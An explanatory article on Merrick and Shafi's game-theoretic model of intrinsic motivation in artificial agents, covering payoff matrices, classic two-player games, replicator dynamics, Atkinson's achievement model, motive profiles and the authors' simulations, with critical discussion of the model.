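# Game-theoretic incentive models of intrinsic motivation in artificial systems

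## Games, payoffs and rewards

Intrinsic motivation is a drive to act for something in the activity itself or in the agent's own state, rather than for an external reward. Psychologists developed the idea to explain play, exploration and curiosity in animals and people. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have since built versions of it into programs that seek novelty, control over their surroundings, or tasks at a preferred level of challenge.

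Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* (Merrick and Shafi, 2013) combines game theory with the study of motivation by treating a motive as something that changes how a player values a game's payoffs. Two players with different motives can then respond to the same payoff table as if they faced different ones. In other models of intrinsic motivation, the opponent is the agent's environment, a predictor inside the agent, or another learner that sets the agent tasks.

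### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Ryan and Deci's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000) gives the standard definitions. Intrinsic motivation means doing an activity for its "inherent satisfactions", while extrinsic motivation means doing it to reach some separable outcome. In their examples, one student does homework out of curiosity and another does it to win a teacher's approval, and the two may work equally hard. A third does it because she thinks it will help her career. Ryan and Deci count her as extrinsically motivated even though nobody is pushing her, because she values the work for what it leads to.

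Experimenters often measure intrinsic motivation after the reward is gone, because intrinsic and extrinsic motives can produce the same behaviour while a reward is on offer. In the "free choice" procedure, participants first work on a task, some for a reward and some without one. The experimenter then tells them that the task is over and leaves them alone with it and a few distractions. Experimenters interpret more time spent on the task during this period as greater intrinsic motivation. This assumes that participants no longer have an extrinsic reason to do the task, such as hope of approval.

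The definition does not specify whether the satisfaction lies in the task or in the person. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Intrinsic Motivation* puts the word "reward" in quotation marks and identifies it with the interest or enjoyment that accompanies the activity. This usage is convenient for anyone building an agent, because a program can represent a reward as a number.

Merrick and Shafi stretch the term further. They define an incentive as a value proportional to payoff and class payoff in a game as an external incentive, like money. They use "intrinsic" for a player's preference among levels of incentive. Each player has an optimally motivating incentive, which need not be the highest available. A strict reader of Ryan and Deci could object that a player who wants a middling payoff still wants a separable outcome.

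### The payoff matrix

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan of play, and in a one-move game it can be as simple as "choose action C". With two players and two actions, C and D, there are four combinations. A payoff matrix shows the payoffs for each combination in its own cell, with Player 1's payoff first.

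| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | R, R | S, T |
| **Player 1: D** | T, S | P, P |

C stands for "cooperate" and D for "defect". R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Merrick and Shafi consider games in which T exceeds R and R exceeds P. These are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

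Game theorists usually use payoffs to represent everything a player cares about, which leaves nothing for a motive to change. Merrick and Shafi's model needs a narrower definition of payoff, as the number the game assigns before any motive is taken into account.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects are held in separate cells, and the police don't have enough evidence to convict them of the main crime. Each suspect can keep quiet (C) or inform on the other (D). The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Here, T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1.

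| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1: D** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 for cooperating (C) and 4 for defecting (D). If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given choice by the other, so D is the best reply in both cases. That makes D strictly dominant, meaning it earns more than C whatever the other player does. The matrix is symmetric, so Player 2 should defect too, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

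A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. At (C, C), either player can get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. At (C, D) or (D, C), the cooperator can get 2 instead of 1 by defecting. At (D, D), a player who switches to cooperating gets 1 instead of 2, so (D, D) is the only equilibrium.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs, with no assumption about how the other reasons. It also uses only the order of the payoffs, so T = 400 would give the same result. The exact values matter for other purposes. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, more than the average of 2.5 they would get by taking turns exploiting each other, and many authors require this of a repeated dilemma. The payoffs are also evenly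 spaced, which matters when a model measures how far a payoff is from some preferred level.

People do not reliably play the equilibrium. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into unconditional defection. John Nash, who had defined the equilibrium, replied that a hundred-round game differs from a single round, so the result did not show that defecting once would be irrational. The prospect of further rounds may therefore be enough to explain cooperation that a theorist attributes to a special motive.

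### Chicken, Leader and Battle of the Sexes

When T > R > P, the game depends on where S ranks. S is the lowest payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it ranks between R and P in Chicken. In Chicken, two motorists drive at each other, and each can swerve (C) or drive straight on (D). S ranks above P because a driver who swerves alone loses face, which is better than a collision.

If S moves up again, the game becomes Leader. Two pedestrians reach a turnstile together, and each can wait (C) or walk (D). If both walk, they get in each other's way, which is the worst outcome. If both wait, both lose time. If only one walks, the one who walks does best and the one who follows does second best.

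With S at the top the game is Battle of the Sexes. Two friends like different entertainments but would rather go out together than alone. Each can insist on the favourite (C) or give way (D). If exactly one gives way, they go together, and the friend who insisted gets S, the best payoff in the game. (The name "sucker's payoff" has stopped making sense by this point.)

| Game | Order | Pure equilibria | Chance of C in the mixed equilibrium, with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 1 in that order |
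|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | (D, D) | none |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | (C, D), (D, C) | 1/2 |
| Leader | T > S > R > P | (C, D), (D, C) | 1/2 |
| Battle of the Sexes | S > T > R > P | (C, D), (D, C) | 3/4 |

In the last three games, the best reply to C is D and the best reply to D is C, so neither action dominates. Each game has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomness, and the players prefer different ones.

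Each of these games also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A player using a mixed strategy picks between C and D at random with fixed probabilities, and is judged to receive the average payoff. If Player 2 chooses C with probability q, Player 1 expects qR + (1 − q)S from C and qT + (1 − q)P from D. Player 1 is willing to randomise only when these are equal, which happens at q = (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)). In Chicken, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, q is 1/2. In Leader, mixing gives each player an average of 2.5, less than even the follower gets at a pure equilibrium. Mixed strategies matter in theory because, once they are allowed, every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes.

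Rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In any pair of pure strategies, at least one player would do better by switching, but if both players choose each option a third of the time, neither can gain by changing. The game is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, since the two players' payoffs add up to between 4 and 6, depending on the cell. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. By the minimax theorem, the highest minimum a player can guarantee equals the lowest expected payoff to which the opponent can hold that player. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses this theorem as the starting point for competitive learning.

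### Replicator dynamics

An equilibrium is a resting point, and finding one leaves open how players would get there. Replicator dynamics describe one route. Picture a large population in which every member always plays the same strategy. Members meet at random and collect payoffs, and strategies that earn more than average become more frequent. In the notation of the teaching text *Replicator Dynamics*:

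dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population playing strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's current payoff, and φ is the population's average payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, if x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x. A defector earns 4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x, which is always 1 more. The population average is 2 + x, so the replicator equation reduces to dx/dt = −x(1 − x). This is negative for any mixed population, so cooperation dies out and the average payoff falls towards 2. A population of only cooperators would stay that way unless at least a few defectors entered it.

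The share x can also stand for the probability that one player chooses C, which rises or falls with experience, so nothing in this depends on biology. Merrick and Shafi use a version with separate equations for the two players to model cultural learning. In support, they cite a 1997 result by Borgers and Sarin that a simple learning rule for repeated play converges to replicator dynamics.

The stable outcome of Chicken, which biologists call the Hawk-Dove game, depends on whether the players come from one population or two. In a single population, the mixed strategy resists invasion by any other. With two populations, the mixed strategy is unstable, and eventually one population always swerves while the other never does.

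### Reinforcement learning

A matrix game ends after one choice, whereas reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of choices. Sutton and Barto (2018) define its terms in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

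The aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over time. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the first counts for about a third of its original value.

Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty cans. The state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 for running flat, because somebody then has to rescue the robot. Recharging gives no immediate reward, but a policy that includes it may have a higher return because the robot avoids the penalty and can search again. A reward-driven agent maximises a reward of this kind, whose amount the environment or the designer fixes.

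Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Under this convention, computing a reward internally doesn't make it intrinsic. A curiosity signal from the robot's own circuits enters the mathematics in the same way as the reward for collecting a can. The two differ in how the amount is determined, since a can is worth 1 however much the robot has learned, whereas a bonus for surprise shrinks as the robot's predictions improve.

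### Three meanings of a game with an environment

Writers sometimes describe an agent as playing a game with its environment, and they can mean three different things by it.

They may mean only that the environment sets the payoffs. The can-collecting robot faces fixed rules about batteries and cans, and those rules do not change to counter its actions. Ding describes ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning in these terms. There is only one player, so the problem is to find the best policy, and the concept of equilibrium is not needed.

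Or they may mean that the environment contains other players. An agent's return then depends on their policies as well as its own, so a policy can be judged only relative to what the others do. The four matrix games are of this kind. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides such settings into cooperative ones, where the agents share a reward, competitive ones, where the rewards sum to zero, and mixed-motive ones. It also points out that while the other agents are still learning, the environment keeps changing from each agent's point of view, a difficulty that a lone learner does not have.

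The third meaning treats the environment as a player. LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2006) models uncertainty as interference from a decision maker called nature. Its section *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* gives a robot two ways to plan against nature. The robot can assume that nature knows its move and will pick the costliest response, and choose the action with the lowest worst-case cost. Or it can assume that nature draws its moves from fixed probabilities, estimated from past observation, and choose the action with the lowest average cost. These assumptions can lead to different actions. In LaValle's example, worst-case planning selects an action whose cost never exceeds 1, while one set of probabilities favours another action with an average cost of −1, a net gain. The worst-case assumption makes the game in effect zero-sum. Nature has no interests of its own,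 but the robot treats it as hostile to get a cautious policy.

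## Incentive and motive: preferring a particular level of reward

The idea that someone might prefer a middling incentive to a large one comes from research on how people choose between easy and hard tasks. Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, proposed that the strength of a person's motivation to do something is the product of three quantities:

motivation = motive × expectancy × incentive

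The motive is a person's stable capacity to get satisfaction from a certain kind of thing. Expectancy is the person's estimate of the probability that acting will bring that thing about. The incentive is how attractive the thing is in the current situation.

### Atkinson's risk-taking model

Atkinson applied this formula to tasks where people can succeed or fail and nothing is at stake except the success itself. Let P be the person's estimate of the chance of success. Atkinson assumed that people value success more when the task is harder, and set the incentive of success at 1 − P. If Mₛ is the strength of the motive to succeed, the pull towards the task is Mₛ × P × (1 − P).

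Failure has the opposite pattern, because failing at an easy task is more embarrassing than failing at a hard one. Atkinson set the incentive of failure at −P, and its probability is 1 − P. If M_f is the strength of the motive to avoid failure, the push away from the task is M_f × (1 − P) × (−P). Adding the two gives:

resultant motivation = (Mₛ − M_f) × P(1 − P)

| Chance of success, P | Incentive of success, 1 − P | P(1 − P) | Result if Mₛ = 2, M_f = 1 | Result if Mₛ = 1, M_f = 2 |
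|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

At P = 0.1 a success would be worth a lot but is unlikely, and at P = 0.9 it is likely but worth little. The product of probability and value is highest at P = 0.5, so someone whose hope of success outweighs their fear of failure should choose a task with even odds.

When a person's fear of failure outweighs their hope of success, every task has a negative value for them, and the task with even odds has the lowest. They would rather not take part. If they have to choose, the model predicts that they will pick the easiest task, where failure is unlikely, or the hardest, where failure is no disgrace. The prediction changes if somebody else assigns the task. Success is then the only way to avoid failure, so Atkinson expected both hopeful and fearful people to try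 hardest when the odds are even.

Motivation also changes with experience, because the incentive depends on P. A hopeful person who fails at a task with P = 0.8 should become keener on it, because if P falls to 0.7, P(1 − P) rises from 0.16 to 0.21. Repeated success pushes P towards 1 and interest in the task towards zero, so the person moves on to something harder.

In a standard expected-value calculation, by contrast, the value of a prize does not depend on the chance of winning it. In *Subjective probability and decision under uncertainty*, Feather compared several psychological theories of choice and singled out whether value depends on probability as a question that experiments could settle. Atkinson and colleagues had offered people bets with the same average return, such as 30 cents for certain or a one-in-six chance of $1.80. People who scored high on achievement motivation chose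 intermediate odds more often than low scorers did, even though winning took no skill.

The model fits people's choices of task only roughly. In two early experiments, the high scorers' motivation peaked when their chance of success was about 0.33, not the 0.5 the model predicts. Atkinson suggested that a strong motive to succeed makes people overestimate their chances. This fits two earlier studies in which people with more achievement motivation expected to do better.

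In a 1960 experiment by Atkinson and Litwin, 45 people threw rings at a peg from any distance they chose, up to 15 feet. Those with a strong motive to succeed and little fear of failure chose middle distances 82% of the time. Those with the opposite pattern chose middle distances 48% of the time, very close ones 32%, and far ones 20%. The fearful group's choices were more spread out, but it still chose middle distances most often, which the model predicts it should like least. One possible reason is that the personality tests compared people with each other, so someone in the "fearful" group might still have had a motive to succeed that was stronger than their fear of failure.

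Merrick, in *A Computational Model of Achievement Motivation for Artificial Agents*, repeated the ring-toss experiment with simulated agents. Every agent that used Atkinson's formula chose a moderate distance, because changing the strengths of its motives changed the height of the curve without moving the peak. Merrick gave even the fearful agents a motive to succeed of at least 0.8 and a motive to avoid failure of at most 0.3, so the reversal never occurred. Merrick then replaced the formula with the difference between two S-shaped curves, one for approaching success and one for avoiding failure, and shifting either curve moves the peak.

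The new agents' choices did not differ significantly from people's in any of twelve comparisons, which covered four personality groups and three ranges of distance. This is weak evidence that the agents choose as people do, because Merrick set separate parameter ranges for each group and a sample of 45 people could be too small to show a real difference.

### Achievement, affiliation and power

Atkinson's model covers one motive, achievement. Psychologists often study it alongside affiliation, the desire for friendly contact with others, and power, the desire to influence or control them. Merrick and Shafi associate each motive with a level of incentive:

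- Achievement favours moderate incentives, following Atkinson.
- Affiliation favours low incentives, or goals with a high chance of success. Merrick and Shafi interpret this as a way of avoiding public competition and conflict, and acknowledge that psychologists have developed less mathematical theory for affiliation than for achievement.
- Power favours high incentives, because winning them gives a person control over resources that others want. Merrick and Shafi cite a 1973 study by McClelland and Watson as evidence that the satisfaction of this motive depends only on the incentive and not on the chance of success.

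Putting all three motives on one scale is a large simplification. Atkinson described the names of motives as names for classes of incentives: pride in accomplishment, a sense of belonging, a feeling of being in control. Later psychologists have kept this view. According to Stanton, Hall and Schultheiss's *Properties of motive-specific incentives* (2010), people with a high need for achievement enjoy mastering challenging tasks, while people with a high need for power enjoy having an impact on others. Schultheiss and Koellner (2021) likewise define implicit motives, which operate outside awareness, by the classes of incentives they lead people to seek. On this account, power-motivated and achievement-motivated people want different kinds of reward, rather than different amounts of the same kind.

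The problem is worst for affiliation, since a low payoff does not in itself bring two players closer. The motive as modelled here also involves no concern for the other player's payoff, which Samothrakis (2018), in *Kathryn E. Merrick*, a review of Merrick's later book, found counter-intuitive. Some later work adds a social factor. In *Artificial Agents Inspired by Human Motivation Psychology for Teamwork in Hazardous Environments*, Arukgoda, Lakshika and colleagues simulated firefighters who also considered how many teammates were near a goal. Affiliation-motivated firefighters preferred low-risk goals with teammates nearby, and power-motivated ones preferred high-risk goals with no teammates nearby.

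### Motive profiles and the optimally motivating incentive

Most people have all three motives to some degree. In *Achievement, affiliation and power* (2011), Merrick and Shafi represented each motive as a hump-shaped curve over a scale of incentive from 0 to 1, and added the three curves to make a motive profile. Di Pietrantonio (2018), in *A Computational Model of Team-based Dynamics in the Workplace*, used the same model to simulate teams of workers. With Di Pietrantonio's numbers, the power curve is:

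S / (1 + e^(20(0.6 − I))) − S / (1 + e^(20(0.9 − I)))

Here I is the incentive and S is the strength of the motive. The first term rises from near 0 to near S as I passes 0.6. The second does the same around 0.9, so subtracting it leaves a hump between 0.6 and 0.9. The 20 sets how steep the sides are. For the achievement motive, the hump lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and for the affiliation motive, between 0.1 and 0.3.

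The sum of the three curves is the motivation function m(I), which gives the agent's tendency to act at each level of incentive. The optimally motivating incentive, I\*, is the value of I at which m(I) is highest. Merrick and Shafi call an agent power-motivated if its I\* is high, achievement-motivated if it is moderate, and affiliation-motivated if it is low. In one of their examples, m(I) peaks at 0.8, so the agent is power-motivated.

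The range that counts as "moderate" is not settled. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the 2013 framework places achievement motivation between 3 and 3.5. In *The Role of Implicit Motives in Strategic Decision-Making*, Merrick (2015) simulated the dilemma with values of 3.9 for power, 2.6 for achievement and 1.1 for affiliation, which puts achievement below the earlier range. The curves can also be adjusted. In *Profiles of Achievement, Affiliation and Power Motivation*, Merrick (2016) tuned three profiles for roulette with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate settings, then tried them in the Prisoner's Dilemma and reported similarities to human players.

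The 2013 framework keeps only I\* from the profile and ranks outcomes by how close their incentives are to it. This can reverse the agent's preferences when the profile has two peaks. Suppose, in Di Pietrantonio's version, that affiliation and power both have strength 2 and achievement has strength 1. The profile then has a peak of about 1.87 at I = 0.24 and a higher one of about 2.46 at I = 0.70, with a dip to about 1.17 near I = 0.45. Under the full profile, the agent prefers an incentive of 0.24 to one of 0.45, but if only I\* = 0.70 is kept, it prefers 0.45 because that is closer to 0.70.

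Merrick and Shafi acknowledge part of this problem. They mention a "leadership" profile, in which achievement and power are about equally strong, and note that such an agent would have more than one I\*. Whether it does depends on the shape of the curves. In Di Pietrantonio's version of the leadership profile, with achievement and power at 2 and affiliation at 1, the humps merge into a single peak at about 0.67. (Di Pietrantonio puts it at 0.626, but the formula is higher at 0.67.)

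Even with one peak, distance from I\* can be misleading. Incentives of 0.44 and 0.90 are equally far from 0.67, but in the leadership profile the tendency is about 2.1 at 0.44 and only about 1.1 at 0.90.

### Utility, risk aversion and "good enough"

An agent with a moderate I\* may turn down a larger payoff for a smaller one. Other kinds of agents can appear to do the same for different reasons.

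A utility function converts payoffs into the value a person places on them. Merrick and Shafi use a common textbook definition, in which utility always rises with payoff but rises more slowly as payoff grows. If utility is the square root of payoff, for example, a payoff of 100 has a utility of 10 and a payoff of 4 has a utility of 2, so an even chance of each gives an average utility of 6. A guaranteed payoff of 40 has a utility of about 6.3, so a person with this utility function will take it over the gamble, although the gamble pays 52 on average. This preference is called risk aversion, and it only affects choices that involve risk. Offered a choice between a guaranteed 40 and a guaranteed 100, the same person takes 100, whereas an agent with I\* = 40 still takes 40.

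An aspiration level in the sense of "good enough" is different again. Someone who will settle for 40 stops looking once they find an offer of at least 40, perhaps because searching takes effort. If the first offer is 100, they accept it happily. The agent with I\* = 40 treats 100 as a miss, and a worse one than 20, since 100 is 60 away from 40 and 20 is only 20 away. (Psychologists also use "level of aspiration" for the difficulty of the goal a person sets, which is how Atkinson uses it.)

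The contrast with utility holds only if utility is defined narrowly, as a function that rises with payoff. Many economists call any function that represents a consistent ranking of outcomes a utility function. By that standard, m(I) is a utility function with a peak in the middle, and an agent that maximises it is a utility maximiser with unusual preferences. Merrick and Shafi's model is novel in where those preferences come from and in the shapes it allows m(I) to take.

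### Whether the preference is intrinsic

Merrick and Shafi class payoff as an external incentive, and novelty, difficulty and complexity as internal ones. They still call the motivation to seek payoff intrinsic, because the preference for a particular level of it is the individual's own.

This reason is too broad to separate intrinsic motivation from extrinsic. A greedy player's preference for more money is just as internal as another player's preference for a moderate amount. In the model, an agent whose I\* equals the highest payoff ranks outcomes in the same order as a payoff maximiser. If its motivation is intrinsic, so is that of the reward-driven agents Merrick and Shafi want to contrast it with.

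A better defence would be that payoff represents challenge. In Atkinson's model, the incentive of success is 1 − P, where P is the probability of success, so someone who prefers a middling incentive prefers a task of middling difficulty, which is a feature of the activity. The review *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes "optimal level" theories, in which animals also prefer a certain level of some feature of the activity. They lose interest in familiar surroundings, explore slightly more complex ones and avoid those that are far too complex.

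In a payoff matrix, however, a high payoff need not be hard to get. Suppose that Player 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates nine times out of ten. Player 1 then has a 90% chance of getting the highest payoff, 4, by defecting. Atkinson's formula would give this easy success an incentive of 0.1, but Merrick and Shafi's model gives it the highest incentive in the game. Incentive is a better guide to difficulty when a designer ties the two together. Arukgoda and colleagues scored their firefighters' goals by risk and importance, from 1 for clearing fuel around a slow-burning tree to 13 for putting out a burning house. A firefighter who prefers a middling score is therefore at least partly choosing a moderate level of danger.

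## How a motive changes the game a player sees

Merrick and Shafi use a player's optimally motivating incentive, I\*, to rewrite the payoff matrix. If I_max is the highest payoff in the game, a payoff I has the perceived value:

I′ = I_max − |I − I\*|

The vertical bars mean the distance between I and I\*, regardless of which is larger. A payoff equal to I\* has the highest possible value, and each unit above or below I\* reduces that value by one. The constant I_max does not affect behaviour, because adding the same amount to every value does not change how they compare. It keeps the numbers on the scale of the original game, so that a player whose I\* equals the highest payoff perceives the original matrix exactly.

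Applying the formula to every cell, with each player's own I\*, gives the perceived game.

### One dilemma, four values of I\*

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player with I\* = 3.8 perceives each payoff as 4 minus its distance from I\*. The temptation payoff T = 4 is 0.2 away, so its perceived value T′ is 4 − 0.2 = 3.8. The reward R = 3 is 0.8 away, so R′ is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2.

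| | I\* = 3.8 | I\* = 3.2 | I\* = 2.5 | I\* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T′ (payoff 4) | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| R′ (payoff 3) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| P′ (payoff 2) | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| S′ (payoff 1) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Best reply to C | D | C | C | C |
| Best reply to D | D | D | D | C |

At I\* = 3.8 the numbers have moved but their order is the same. The player still perceives a Prisoner's Dilemma and still defects.

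At I\* = 3.2 the player would rather have 3 than 4, and so cooperates with a cooperator. Against a defector the choice is between 1 and 2, and 2 is closer to 3.2, so the player defects. If both players have this I\*, they perceive the following game:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 3.8, 3.8 | 1.8, 3.2 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3.2, 1.8 | 2.8, 2.8 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. Game theorists call a game with this order of payoffs a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player is likely enough to cooperate. The tipping point, which Merrick and Shafi call M, is the probability at which C and D have the same average value:

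M = (P′ − S′) / ((P′ − S′) + (R′ − T′))

Here M is 1 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.625. A player should cooperate if they think the other will cooperate with a probability above 0.625, and otherwise defect.

At I\* = 2.5, the payoffs 3 and 2 are equally good and 4 and 1 are equally bad, so the player only wants to make the same choice as the other player, and M is 1/2.

At I\* = 1.2, cooperation dominates, but not out of goodwill. The player most values a payoff of 1, which it gets by cooperating with a defector. When two such players meet, both cooperate and receive 3, which they value at 2.2. Mutual defection would have given them 2, which they value at 3.2. This is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, with C and D swapped, although someone who looked only at the payoffs would see two cooperative players doing well.

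### The two thresholds

These cases follow from two comparisons, which alone determine the player's best replies. Against a cooperator, a player gets R by cooperating or T by defecting and prefers whichever is closer to I\*, so the preference switches when I\* crosses their midpoint, (T + R)/2. Against a defector, the player gets S by cooperating or P by defecting, and the preference switches at (P + S)/2.

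With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the thresholds are 3.5 and 1.5. Defection dominates above 3.5 and cooperation dominates below 1.5. If both players are between the thresholds, the game has two pure equilibria, (C, C) and (D, D).

Merrick and Shafi prove theorems for three ranges of I\* in this dilemma: 3.5 to 4 for power motivation, 3 to 3.5 for achievement, and 1 to 1.5 for affiliation. They study the range from 1.5 to 3, half of the scale, only through simulations. The rule also applies there, and it shows that the achievement range isn't special in its equilibria, since two players with I\* = 2 face the same pair of equilibria as two with I\* = 3.2. Players with I\* above 2.5 prefer mutual cooperation, while those below 2.5 prefer mutual defection because its payoff of 2 is closer to their I\* than the payoff of 3 from cooperating.

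The rule also makes the exact payoffs matter. Raising T from 4 to 400, which makes no difference to a payoff maximiser, moves the upper threshold from 3.5 to 201.5. A player with I\* = 100 then cooperates with a cooperator, taking 3 instead of 400, because 3 is 97 away from 100 and 400 is 300 away.

### Leader, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes

The same two midpoints determine the outcomes of the other three games, but in these games S is greater than P, so the player with the higher I\* cooperates against a defector. The table assumes that both players' values of I\* fall in the same range and that the payoffs are again 4, 3, 2 and 1, assigned in each game's own order.

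| Game | Best reply to C switches at | Best reply to D switches at | High I\* | Middle I\* | Low I\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3.5 | 1.5 | D dominates | (C, C) and (D, D) | C dominates |
| Leader | 3 | 2 | (C, D) and (D, C) | C dominates | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 1.5 | (C, D) and (D, C) | C dominates | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2.5 | 2.5 | (C, D) and (D, C) | no middle range | (C, C) and (D, D) |

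In all four games, a player whose I\* is above the midpoint of the two highest payoffs still perceives the original type of game. Merrick and Shafi prove this for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Leader and state it for the other two. At lower values of I\*, one named game can turn into another. In Leader, the pedestrian who walks first gets 4 and the one who follows gets 3. With I\* between 3 and 3.5, each would rather follow than lead, so the one who still has to go first makes a sacrifice. The order of perceived values is then that of Battle of the Sexes. Battle of the Sexes itself becomes Leader when I\* is between 3 and 3.5, and Chicken when I\* is between 2.5 and 3.

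In Chicken, swerving dominates over two thirds of the scale. Merrick and Shafi compare this with people's reluctance to play Chicken at all, since refusing to play is much the same as swerving.

The results for low I\* are harder to defend as psychology. With I\* = 1.2, a motorist facing an oncoming car that will not swerve prefers to drive on, because a collision has a payoff of 1 and swerving has a payoff of 2. Merrick and Shafi attribute the collision to an affiliation-motivated wish to avoid conflict that backfires. They compare it with evidence that affiliation-motivated people underperform because they miss chances to cooperate. But the motorist in the model drives on because it prefers low payoffs and a crash has the lowest payoff in Chicken, not because it wants to avoid anything.

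### The simulations

The equilibria leave open which outcome a pair of players would reach. Merrick and Shafi simulated 100 pairs of agents playing each game for thirty rounds. Every agent started with a random probability of cooperating, and replicator dynamics changed the probabilities from round to round. If p is one agent's probability of cooperating and q is the other's, then in each round p changes by:

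Δp = p(1 − p) × [q(R′ − T′) − (1 − q)(P′ − S′)]

The expression in square brackets is the average advantage of cooperating over defecting, measured in perceived values. The factor p(1 − p) makes p change slowly when an agent already makes the same choice nearly every time. The equation for q is the same with p and q exchanged. Both agents in a pair had the same I\*, which Merrick and Shafi lowered from 4.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2.

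In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs moved towards mutual defection when I\* was 3.6 or more. When I\* was from 1.6 to 3.4, some pairs settled on mutual cooperation and others on mutual defection, depending on where they started. At 1.4 and 1.2, all pairs settled on mutual cooperation.

Merrick and Shafi also report that mutual cooperation became more frequent as I\* fell from 3.0 to 1.6. The equation implies this only below I\* = 2, where M falls to 0.375 at I\* = 1.8 and to about 0.17 at I\* = 1.6. For any I\* between 2 and 3, R′ − T′ and P′ − S′ are both 1, so M stays at 1/2 and agents with the same starting probabilities learn identically. Any increase in cooperation as I\* falls from 3.0 to 2.0 must therefore come from the random starting points.

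The trend below I\* = 2 is odd because these agents prefer mutual defection. At I\* = 1.6, they value mutual defection at 3.6 and mutual cooperation at 2.6, yet most pairs learn to cooperate because it is safer. Cooperating gives an agent a perceived value of 2.6 if its partner cooperates and 3.4 if its partner defects, while defecting gives 1.6 or 3.6. An agent that is unsure what its partner will do therefore does better on average by cooperating. As both agents learn this, they move away from mutual defection, even though both prefer it.

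In Leader, agents with a high I\* sorted themselves into one leader and one follower, but the sorting took longer as I\* fell. In the mixed equilibrium, the probability of waiting at the turnstile is 1/(I\* − 2) when I\* is between 3 and 4, so it rises from 1/2 at 4.0 to 5/6 at 3.2. Because both agents are then more likely to wait, they take longer to settle who goes first. Once I\* fell below 3, agents no longer sorted into leaders and followers. In Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, agents initially reached the asymmetric outcomes more directly as I\* fell, because giving way had become more attractive.

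These simulations use the same perceived values and best replies as the theorems. They check the algebra and show how fast agents learn, but their agreement with the theorems is not independent evidence that the model describes people.

### Pairs with different motives

Merrick and Shafi also paired agents with I\* = 3.9 with agents with I\* = 1.1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents with I\* = 3.9 became exploiters and the others became martyrs, their term for agents that cooperate with a defector. This outcome is stable because defection dominates for the exploiter and cooperation dominates for the martyr. Their payoffs are 4 and 1, and each agent's own payoff has a perceived value of 3.9 out of a possible 4. Both are about as satisfied as the model allows, although the martyr receives the lowest payoff in the game.

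For the other three games, Merrick and Shafi report that agents with high I\* tended to be leaders, exploiters and "heroes" (their name for a friend who gives way in Battle of the Sexes), while agents with low I\* tended to be followers, chickens and "selfish". The table of best replies does not support treating these roles as lasting. In each of these games, the best reply for an agent with I\* = 3.9 is to do the opposite of its partner, and for an agent with I\* = 1.1 it is to do the same, so no pair of pure strategies can satisfy both.

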